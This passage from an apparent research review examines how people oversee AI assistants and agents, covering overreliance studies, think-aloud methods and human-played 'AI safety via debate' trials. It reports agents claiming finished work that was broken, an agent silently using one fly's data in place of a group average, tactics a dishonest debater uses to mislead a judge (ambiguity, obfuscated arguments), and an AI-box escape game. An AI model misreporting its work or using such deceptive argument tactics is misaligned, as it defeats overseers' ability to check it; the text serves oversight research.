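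The developers most often stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Many wanted the agent to stop and ask before changing critical code, or when their instructions were ambiguous. The timing problem is similar to the one in Gu's study, but here an agent that doesn't pause at the right moment can go on to do the wrong work.

Of the developers, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked right, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but wrong. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as connecting to the internet or running a destructive command, without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% said they often did this, which was not a significant difference.

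Approving an action without close review is not overreliance if the action is harmless, and the survey cannot show how many were harmful. It does show that someone who is careful with one kind of output may not be careful with another. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

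Khadpe's prediction is harder to check, because none of these studies varied the assistant's description. The surveyed developers kept using agents that often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. But the survey included only current users, so it can't show how many others stopped using agents because they were disappointed.

The newer work confirms that liking an assistant is a poor guide to how much it helps. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research group METR, developers estimated in an exit survey how much AI had changed their speed. Wu and colleagues report that the developers believed AI had made them faster, although they took 19% longer. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' mistaken belief is more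 worrying for wizard studies that rely on ratings.

### Scientists checking an agent on their own data

Gu's assistant gave advice and left the analyst to act on it. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, instead studied Claude Science, an agent that writes and runs the analysis itself. Ten scientists who study the position of cells in tissue used it on their own data for about an hour, thinking aloud as they worked.

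Eight of the ten had trouble following what the agent was doing. One was removing background signal from an image and already had the result when he noticed that the agent was still working. He said he would stop it because he didn't know what it was doing. He then looked through its files, opened the image in a separate viewer, and concluded that the result was correct.

In this study the scientists needed to know when to interrupt the agent, whereas Gu's wizard had to guess when the analyst would welcome an interruption. A scientist in the pilot study wanted the agent to pause at an intermediate image and ask for directions. A wizard who only offers suggestions cannot reveal this problem, because the participant does all the work and always knows how far along it is.

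Checking also took effort that Gu's study did not require. The agent produced static pictures, but the scientists wanted to zoom in, switch markers on and off and compare the computed cell boundaries with the tissue. Four of them moved to the separate viewer, and one got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

Hugie and colleagues rated how closely the scientists inspected a result at 209 moments, and the scientists went on without looking at all in only eight of them. The scientists knew their tissue, cared about the results and had two researchers watching, any of which could have made them more careful. There was also no answer key, and the researchers defined verification as an attempt to assess the work, whether or not it established that the work was correct. Their counts therefore show that people looked, but not how many errors they missed.

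## Listening to people think aloud while they check an assistant

When a person accepts a wrong answer, their choice alone doesn't show what went wrong. They may not have checked the answer, may have checked it and missed the mistake, or may have noticed the mistake but assumed that the assistant knew better. Researchers would count all of these as overreliance, but the remedies differ. A reminder might help someone who did not check. Someone who missed the mistake needs more knowledge or a better way of checking, and someone who deferred needs a reason to trust their own judgement.

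Right answers can also leave it unclear whether someone stopped to think. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) examined a test of trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. Psychologists usually assume that people who answer correctly (second) stopped to think, and that people who give the tempting answer (first) did not. In two studies with 201 people, recordings of participants thinking aloud mostly supported this assumption. But some people got the right answer without stopping to think, and others stopped to think and still got it wrong.

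### Which thoughts people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, and that doing so need not change how they think. Whether it does depends on what the researcher asks for. They distinguished three levels of report:

- **Level 1:** The person says something that is already in words, such as a number they are repeating to themselves.
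- **Level 2:** The person puts into words a thought that was in another form, such as an image.
- **Level 3:** The person has to select, infer or explain. For example, drivers who must name every hazard have to keep comparing what they notice with the instruction.

Ericsson and Simon expected only Level 3, in which people explain their thoughts, to change people's thinking, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. In a study of oversight, the instruction "tell me why you trust this answer" may therefore change people's thinking, because they have to look for reasons and may find that they have none. The instruction "say whatever you are thinking" does not require them to justify their trust.

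Many people, especially students, explain themselves out of habit. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, therefore recommend some practice first, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. Someone thinking aloud properly will say things like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". Broken speech like this is a good sign, because people usually tidy up their account when it is meant for a listener.

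Even a good transcript leaves things out, because some thought processes become automatic with practice and people then have few steps to report. A radiologist who says nothing about one corner of an image may still have looked at it.

### Why people misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who try to explain their own behaviour often just offer a plausible theory.

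Ericsson and Simon replied that researchers in studies like this ask people about things they paid no attention to, so people have to guess. The shoppers had presumably not thought about position. They could still have reported accurately on something they did think about, such as how soft one pair felt.

Both arguments seem right, so an overseer's remarks are probably better evidence of what they noticed than of why they trusted the assistant. An overseer who says "the source gives a different date" has clearly seen the discrepancy. If they say "I trust it because it cites sources", they may be right, but researchers would have to add and remove the sources to find out.

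Specific remarks are also better evidence than general ones. Ericsson and Simon point out that anyone can claim to have broken a problem into subgoals, but people would struggle to name a relevant subgoal they had never had. Similarly, "this line ignores refunds" is much stronger evidence that someone checked the code than "I checked the code".

### Whether talking changes performance

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the 1980 theory in a meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* Its 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, where zero means no effect). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked silently. Any kind of speaking tended to slow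 people down.

Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the result comes from a large number of other people's experiments. It is an average, and there are exceptions. *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of visual patterns. Other experiments have found that talking can hurt performance on tasks that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a face. A study that has radiologists think aloud should therefore compare them with radiologists who work silently.

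### Turning speech into data

Researchers analyse a transcript by dividing it into parts, usually one for each decision, and labelling what happens in each. In an invented example, an assistant tells three people that they can end a rental contract with 30 days' notice. The contract, open beside the answer, requires 60. All three accept the answer.

| What the person says | Codes | Interpretation |
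|---|---|---|
| "Thirty days, yeah, that's normal. Next." | Agrees with prior belief; does not open contract | Did not check |
| "Notice, notice... here, within thirty days. Good." (The clause concerns the deposit.) | Opens contract; reads wrong clause | Checked badly |
| "Sixty? Hm. It's probably seen an amendment. Thirty, then." | Notices contradiction; defers to assistant | Deferred against own reading |

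The second interpretation needs a screen recording as well as the words, since the person sounds as though they had checked successfully.

Coders should work without knowing whether the final answer was right. Otherwise they might interpret the same pause as careful thought before a right answer and as inattention before a wrong one. Researchers also often have two people code the same material and calculate Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

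κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder labels half of the decisions "checked", they would agree on about 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

### Giving up a right answer

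In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had people think aloud to investigate why explanations of an AI's predictions often fail to help people catch its mistakes. They chose 26 participants from 237 volunteers. Most were familiar with machine learning, and 73% had graduate degrees. Half the participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from their online biographies.

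After five practice cases, each participant judged 16 cases alone, then the same 16 in a different order with an AI's predictions. The AI was right about ten cases and wrong about six. For eight of the 16, participants saw a feature-based explanation, which used a bar chart or coloured words to show which details had influenced the prediction. For the other eight, they saw an example-based explanation, which gave the two most similar cases in the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. Participants thought aloud only while they had the AI's help.

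Two of the researchers developed the codes together on four participants' recordings and divided the other 22 between them. They coded each decision without knowing whether it was correct. Because each of those 22 recordings had only one coder, we don't know how often the two would have agreed.

With feature-based explanations, participants did about as well as they had alone. They got 60.6% right on incomes, compared with 61.1% alone, and 64.4% right on professions, compared with 60.0% alone. With examples, they got about 71% right on both tasks, better than the AI's 62.5%. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions but not quite for incomes.

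Adding up Chen and colleagues' counts for the two tasks shows what happened when the AI was wrong:

| When the AI was wrong | Feature-based explanation | Example-based explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant had been right alone and stayed right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Participant had been wrong alone and became right | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |

With feature-based explanations, participants gave up 18 right answers to follow the AI's wrong predictions. The recordings show differences between these errors that the answers alone would not. In eight cases, participants admitted they had little idea of the answer and went with the prediction. In six, they found the explanation convincing, though some had considered only part of it. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but accepted the prediction anyway.

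The recordings also revealed a problem with the display. One participant said the coloured words led people to "scan the pink, scan the blue" rather than read the biography.

Examples helped most when they showed the AI making mistakes. In 23 decisions the AI was wrong about the case and about both examples, and participants got 20 of these right. When the examples were falsely reassuring, because the AI was right about both but wrong about the case, participants got only 9 of 33 right. A more capable assistant would have fewer past mistakes to show, so its remaining errors would come with this kind of warning less often.

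Nobody in the study saw a prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the feature-based explanations misled people or whether people would have followed the predictions alone just as often. Some participants might also have changed their minds on a second look without any AI, since they had often been guessing. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable, because everyone thought aloud while using both.

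### From remarks to an experiment

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used think-aloud sessions to identify features of an answer that seemed to make people rely on it, then tested those features in an experiment. This largely avoids Nisbett and Wilson's objection, because the researchers didn't have to assume that participants were right about their own reasons.

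In the sessions, held by video call in June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted nine of those answers. Their confidence in those nine averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the correct answers they accepted.

The researchers then asked participants to try the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as telling ChatGPT it was wrong. Participants changed only three of 47 answers, all from wrong to right.

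One researcher coded the recordings and interviews, then refined the categories with the others. Participants mentioned the explanation that came with an answer, any inconsistencies they noticed, and links to sources. One participant at first accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, but after checking sources realised that ChatGPT had the wrong board size.

For the experiment, 308 people recruited online each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance using real AI systems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

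| Share of participants who agreed with Theta | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

A participant in the think-aloud sessions had said that more explanation would make them rely on ChatGPT more. The experiment supported this, but explanations also made people rely more on wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

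Participants often agreed with wrong answers even when Theta offered no support, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a test group could answer correctly. Many participants probably believed the wrong answer already, so the differences between columns are more informative than the percentages.

Contradictions helped people spot wrong answers less than the think-aloud sessions had suggested. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because only three explanations were contradictory, other features of those questions may account for part of the difference. Even so, people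 usually accepted contradictory answers, though they could have found the errors by reading closely.

The best design also depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta is right with probability *p*, people's expected accuracy is 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*) with sources alone and 79.9*p* + 23.1(1 − *p*) with sources and an explanation. The two are equal when *p* is about 57%. Above that, adding the explanation produces more right answers overall, although people catch fewer of the assistant's errors. This calculation assumes that people would treat a better assistant the same way, but it suggests that a company measuring only total accuracy could choose a design that makes oversight worse.

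### Speaking may make people check more

A participant who has to think aloud may feel foolish saying "looks fine" eight times in a row, especially with a researcher listening, and may open a source just to have something to say. Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis doesn't rule this out, because it mainly concerns how well people do a task they are already trying to do. An overseer also decides whether to check at all, and that decision may be much easier to influence.

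Kim and colleagues saw a difference in this direction. People clicked on sources 63.8% of the time in the think-aloud sessions but 25.8% in the experiment, where 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any.

Thinking aloud may explain only some of that gap. The 63.8% appears to represent 30 of the 47 answers that came with sources. Participants had usually asked for those sources, often after the researchers suggested it, and people who request a source are likely to open it. The think-aloud participants also had about an hour and a researcher on the call, while people in the online experiment typically finished in 15 minutes.

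This possible effect makes some think-aloud findings more convincing than others. People who skip a check even while a researcher listens probably skip it at work too, but careful checking in front of a researcher is much weaker evidence of what people normally do. The ten scientists who thought aloud while directing an agent rarely moved on without looking at a result, but they may check less in their usual work.

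Researchers could measure how thinking aloud affects checking by randomly assigning people to work silently or aloud with the same assistant and the same planted errors. If thinking aloud leads people to open more sources or catch more errors, researchers could use the difference to estimate how much to discount other think-aloud results.

### Reporting during the task or afterwards

Researchers can also let people work silently and ask for their thoughts afterwards. This retrospective report doesn't affect how people check the assistant unless they know it is coming, but they may forget what they thought or fill the gaps with guesses. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people reported more when they spoke during a decision than afterwards, and that what they said revealed more about the steps leading up to the choice.

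The delay is a particular problem in oversight research because people often learn in the meantime whether the assistant was right. Volvo's drivers, for example, rated their trust only after they had hit or avoided the object. A report made during the drive would have been better evidence, though talking might have kept them alert.

Ericsson and Simon's distinction between specific and general questions offers a partial solution. Right after a silent session, and before revealing whether the person was right, a researcher could play back the recording of one decision and ask what they remember thinking. A general question such as "How did you usually check the answers?" prompts people to summarise many decisions at once, and they may describe a policy they rarely followed.

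### What people say about overseeing agents

Interviews about AI agents mostly ask general questions of this kind. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. People said they checked less when the stakes were low, they were in a hurry, or the AI had already done well several times. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

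Some people had chosen not to check the AI. Others realised only later that they had not been checking, including one who started paying attention again when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

Nobody was watching when these lapses happened, so the interviews can reveal habits that a think-aloud session might suppress. But the researchers asked specifically for examples of lapses, so the answers can't show how common they are. The answers also leave out lapses that people never noticed.

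Dissanayake and colleagues then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 usable attempts. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

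In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required tests, but much of what they did could not have exposed the error. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the error, but in five of those they did not recognise it.

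The researchers worked this out from messages, test code and logged actions rather than spoken thoughts. These records can show that someone had the revealing output on the screen and moved on, but not how they interpreted it. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the error and 43% when they missed it. A think-aloud recording would have helped most during those pauses, when they may have been reading or reasoning.

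A visible failure may restore people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came right after one in which the tests had failed, compared with 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the interviewees' accounts of relaxing after a run of good results.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents wear down the attention and skill that people need to oversee them. They cite research by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The planted errors in the Python tasks exploited the second assumption.

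Fieldwork can show what such shortcuts miss. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the result.

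Passi co-wrote all three of these works, including Dhanorkar's, so they do not independently confirm one another. The fruit-fly case still shows a limit of think-aloud. If a scientist had thought aloud while comparing the agent's result with the expected one, the transcript would have shown a careful, accurate check, but the wrong method would still have gone unnoticed.

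## People playing AI debaters: the 2019 proposal and the first trials

The biologists found the flaw in the fruit-fly analysis only by going back through the agent's work themselves. Debate is a proposal to have a second AI look for such flaws and win by exposing them. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018. No AI could then argue about a serious question in ordinary language, so the researchers had people play the AIs to find out whether debate might work.

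Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue for experiments in which people play AI debaters. They call this a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique, except that the human replacements "will not be secret". The judge knows the debaters are people, so the method belongs with openly human stand-ins like Turvy rather than hidden wizards.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define debate as a game between two AIs. Both see the same question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins. Developers would train the AIs by having them play this game many times.

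Suppose two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday, with one suggesting Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The judge did not need to know about passports beforehand or compare everything about the two places.

The hypothesis is that the winning strategy is honest. It depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim is wrong, the same training would produce AIs that are good at defending falsehoods.

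Counting prime numbers shows why the claim might hold. Alice, one of the debaters, states how many primes there are below a billion, which is far too many for the judge to count. She then has to give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too. Bob, her opponent, points to the wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

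Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of questions for which the judge could check a single AI's answer. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong.

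### Why people could play the machines

Irving and Askell's argument has four premises:

1. Some methods of training AI, including debate, depend on human judgement, so they may fail if people judge badly.
2. The problems may appear only in tasks, such as discussing values in ordinary language, that the machines of 2019 could not do.
3. People can do these tasks, so they can take the machines' place while the judge's role stays the same.
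4. What researchers learn about judges this way will still be partly true when machines take over as debaters.

How well debate works depends on the judge, because debate could amplify bad judgement as well as good. It could improve the answers of a judge who drops a prejudice when someone points it out. But if the judge likes having the prejudice confirmed, the AI that confirms it would win, and the judge could reach worse answers than they would alone. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they called this only an intuition. They did not know whether people were above the threshold.

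They were also cautious about the last premise, expecting knowledge about people to transfer only partially. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, left out this qualification.

In the proposed game, neither AI has to lie, and both may give the same answer. In the experiments, however, researchers tell one debater to defend a wrong answer, because two people left to choose might both tell the truth out of habit. If the honest debater beats even the best liars, an AI trained to win should end up honest, but a win over poor liars would be very weak evidence of this.

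### What makes a good question

Irving and Askell list nine requirements for a task, including an optional one that it test a known bias, such as racial prejudice. The table compares the two kinds of debate they tried with the other eight requirements.

| Requirement | Debate about an image | Debate between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the true answer | Yes | Roughly, if experts agree on it |
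| A false answer sounds plausible | Yes, the judge sees almost nothing | Yes, if the question is well chosen |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Yes | Yes |
| A full proof would not fit into the debate | Yes | Yes, if the question is well chosen |
| The judge can check some facts | One pixel per debater | A short quotation |
| No human signs of lying | No | Only partly |
| Enough questions, judges and debaters | Endless images | Experts are scarce |
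| The task is realistic | No | Yes |

Several of these criteria conflict. Researchers can be most certain of the answer to an easy question, but the judge may know it too. Realistic questions need expert debaters, who are hard to recruit and have mostly practised telling the truth. If they lie badly, the honest debater will win too often, and debate will look safer than it would be with a machine that lies fluently. People often disagree about the right answer to questions that test a judge's prejudices.

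Irving and Askell suggest covering the requirements with many different experiments. They acknowledge that this would take longer and could miss problems that arise only when several difficulties occur together.

### One pixel of a cat

For the image debate, the researchers built a website that showed a photograph of a cat or a dog to two debaters but not to the judge. One debater argued for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They could draw rectangles, which the judge saw without the picture behind them, and each could reveal a single pixel. They could lie in anything else they told the judge.

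If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing that one pixel. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she told the truth, so the debaters can settle most of the picture without revealing any of it.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice honestly says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he claims it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Each lie commits Bob to a claim about the surrounding pixels, until he runs out of plausible explanations and Alice reveals the pixel that proves him wrong.

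The honest player usually won these informal games, but Irving and Askell were wary of the result. For example, a judge could give each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. A human liar has to invent details and may struggle to keep up with an honest player, who can list what they see. A lying AI might keep up easily, so a judge who relied on this trick could be fooled.

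Irving and colleagues also tried a version without people, in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. This rose to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels, one supporting the right digit and the other a wrong digit it had to name at the start. When the second program could change that digit during the game, accuracy was only 74.4%. People playing dishonest debaters also benefited from changing their story.

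### Two debates between experts

The researchers also held a few informal debates at OpenAI about theoretical computer science, judged by people who did not know the subject. One was about whether two classes of problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. To hide signs of lying, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from the judge, and the researchers then showed it to several other laypeople.

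Even the judge who had attended the debate chose the dishonest debater, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected this easily fixed mistake.

In another debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters disagreed about how quickly a quantum computer could solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar claimed that a known algorithm needed roughly N² steps for a circuit with N inputs. The honest debater said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. For 100 inputs, the liar's figure would be about 10,000 steps, while the method the honest debater cited would need about a million billion.

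Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. Partway through, the liar made up figures for how the algorithm would progress. The honest debater was sure the calculation would fail but admitted they could not say exactly where without working through it. They eventually got the liar to define a single step precisely, then showed that after this step the probabilities no longer added up to one, which contradicted the sentence they had quoted from Wikipedia.

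All the judges, including several who only read the transcript, identified the liar. But the two debates were about different questions and had different rules, so they can't show that the judge's questions made the difference. Irving and Askell present the transcript as an illustration rather than data, and the question in that debate had no proven answer at the time.

Under the new rule, a judge who asks questions is less likely to misunderstand the debate, but a liar who has to answer on the spot is more likely to give themselves away. This makes it harder to rule out that human signs of lying influenced the judge.

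### Physics puzzles

OpenAI ran more extensive trials in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

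Good questions were hard to find. The team had trouble with one about the odd behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed what happened but nobody could find a convincing explanation. Other questions turned out to have a second defensible answer.

At first the debaters wrote freely, in turns of up to 350 characters, and the researchers planned to show the transcripts to many online workers. The researchers worried that these workers would rush, so they switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably.

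Dishonest debaters were hard to hold to a clear position. When asked whether the answer would change if the ice froze unevenly, one pretended not to understand and replied with another question. Dishonest debaters also often split the problem up misleadingly, then made only true statements about the parts.

The team therefore wrote rules to make the debaters narrow their focus, as in the prime-counting game. Each debater gives a short argument of two to four claims and objects to parts of the other's argument. The next round covers only one of the disputed objections, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrowest round.

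Under these rules, dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous terms. One argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does push aside more water, but the tub doesn't overflow because the air no longer pushes any aside. If it means the ice and the air together, they don't push aside more water than before. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the step being challenged, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

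Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know what has happened since. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the claim that the tub overflows. If it says the air is included, they attack the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

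Researchers cannot copy a human debater for cross-examination the way developers can copy an AI. One substitute is to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprises the opponent, which works only if both players act in good faith. Another is to question a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, though the team had not yet tried this. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice but did not report how often judges were right with and without it.

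### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes their story, but it does not help if the story is consistent and neither debater can find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, and they had no solution to it.

They illustrate it with a very large number. A standard test can show that the number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking some size X and claiming that the number has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which.

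A liar can do something similar with almost any false claim, F. They choose a related statement, A, that both debaters think is about as likely to be true as false, and claim that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The liar can then split both claims in a similar way and, with suitable choices, still have only one false claim in the whole argument. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small claims. An honest debater who has to guess which side to challenge each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

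Bob could win the prime-counting game because he always knew which half was wrong. Here he would know only that something was wrong somewhere.

The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a small claim for the honest side to win. Experts may also know an answer from long experience but be unable to explain it in steps a layperson can check.

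Barnes and Christiano did not think the example with the large number would be a problem in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust that kind of argument. The physics arguments worried them more because, as far as they could tell, a liar could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The tactic can work on realistic questions, but we cannot tell from this how often it would succeed, since a more experienced physicist might have spotted some of the flaws.

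Theorists have since found a partial solution. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a statement that the judge will accept if most published papers on the subject support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If in fact no more than half do, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she counted as support, and the chance that she was wrong about it is at least

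(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

He doesn't need to know where the mistakes are, and can repeat the debate until he catches one.

If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the statement, a single mistake could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues' rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. This rule stops a liar from winning with one hidden flaw, but it also excludes honest arguments in which every step matters. Li and colleagues proved that no other rules could do substantially better for this class of problems without further assumptions about human judgement.

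### Which results would carry over to machines

Irving and Askell doubted that a success rate measured with people would hold for advanced AI. They had more hope for comparisons between debate formats. If one format works better than another with human debaters, it may also work better with machines.

If a debate format works better with human debaters because the judge misunderstands less, it may well work better with AI debaters too, since the judge will still be human. The advantage may not last if the format helps only because human debaters get tired or forget what they wrote an hour ago. A commenter in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a forum discussion of the paper, similarly objected that advanced AIs will probably have different strengths from people, so the best format for them may be different too. For instance, cross-examination should be easier with AIs because developers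 can copy them. Letting the judge ask questions could be riskier, because a very persuasive AI might use the questions to work out what the judge wants to hear.

Irving and Askell also thought that a failure would be more credible than a success, because they expected AI to become harder to align as it became more capable. The commenter mentioned an earlier experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to talk a person into releasing it from confinement. The asymmetry makes sense there because if a person can talk their way out, a more persuasive machine probably can too, but a person's failure to get out would not show that the machine would fail.

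Debate is less clear-cut, because more capable AI would also strengthen the honest debater. The failure in the PP and BPP debate came from a misunderstanding that the honest debater could easily have corrected, so it was a poor reason to give up on debate. The obfuscated arguments problem is a more convincing reason, because any debater with limited computing power, human or AI, could face an argument too large to search. A more capable dishonest debater could also construct a larger one.

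### What human participants could still test

AI systems can now play the debaters themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI agents argued about COVID-19 claims in front of human judges. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still sees a use for human debaters. Its chief scientist, Irving, posted its research agenda on the subject, *Cognitive Science*, in August 2025. The reason given there is much the same as in 2019, that people can try out procedures language models cannot yet follow. The institute lists experiments with AI debaters separately.

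UK AISI wants more small trials to improve the design of these experiments, and notes that researchers learned from OpenAI's trials that liars could exploit ambiguity and hidden flaws. It also wants someone to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, which more recent experiments with human debaters have not used. To do that, researchers would need a convincing substitute for questioning someone's earlier state of mind.

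The list also includes prover-estimator debate, which theorists introduced in 2025 to avoid the obfuscated arguments problem. Nobody had tested it in practice when the agenda came out. Like Li and colleagues' newer rules, it works only if small errors in the parts of an argument do not change the overall answer. Theorists can assume this, but a slight rewording might change a real judge's verdict. UK AISI therefore asks for experiments that make small changes to what people see and measure how much the outcome changes.

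Researchers could also test ways to get better judgements from people, such as giving more weight to confident judges, combining several people's verdicts, letting judges discuss a case first, or giving them more time. They could study whether judges ask a more capable AI the questions that would best reveal its mistakes. Weaker AI models may be poor substitutes for human judges in these experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate led people, but not the models, to correct their judgements.

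## Debates between human experts before a judge who cannot check the source

OpenAI's trials showed how a dishonest debater might win, but they gave no reliable figures for how often judges chose the right answer. Researchers at New York University (NYU) measured this with reading-comprehension questions. One group of people read a story and argued about it, another group judged the arguments without seeing the story, and the researchers marked each verdict right or wrong. Debate didn't help the judges in the early experiments but did in a later one, and the team predicted that debates between AI systems would also help once the systems argued well enough.

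### Arguments that did not help readers

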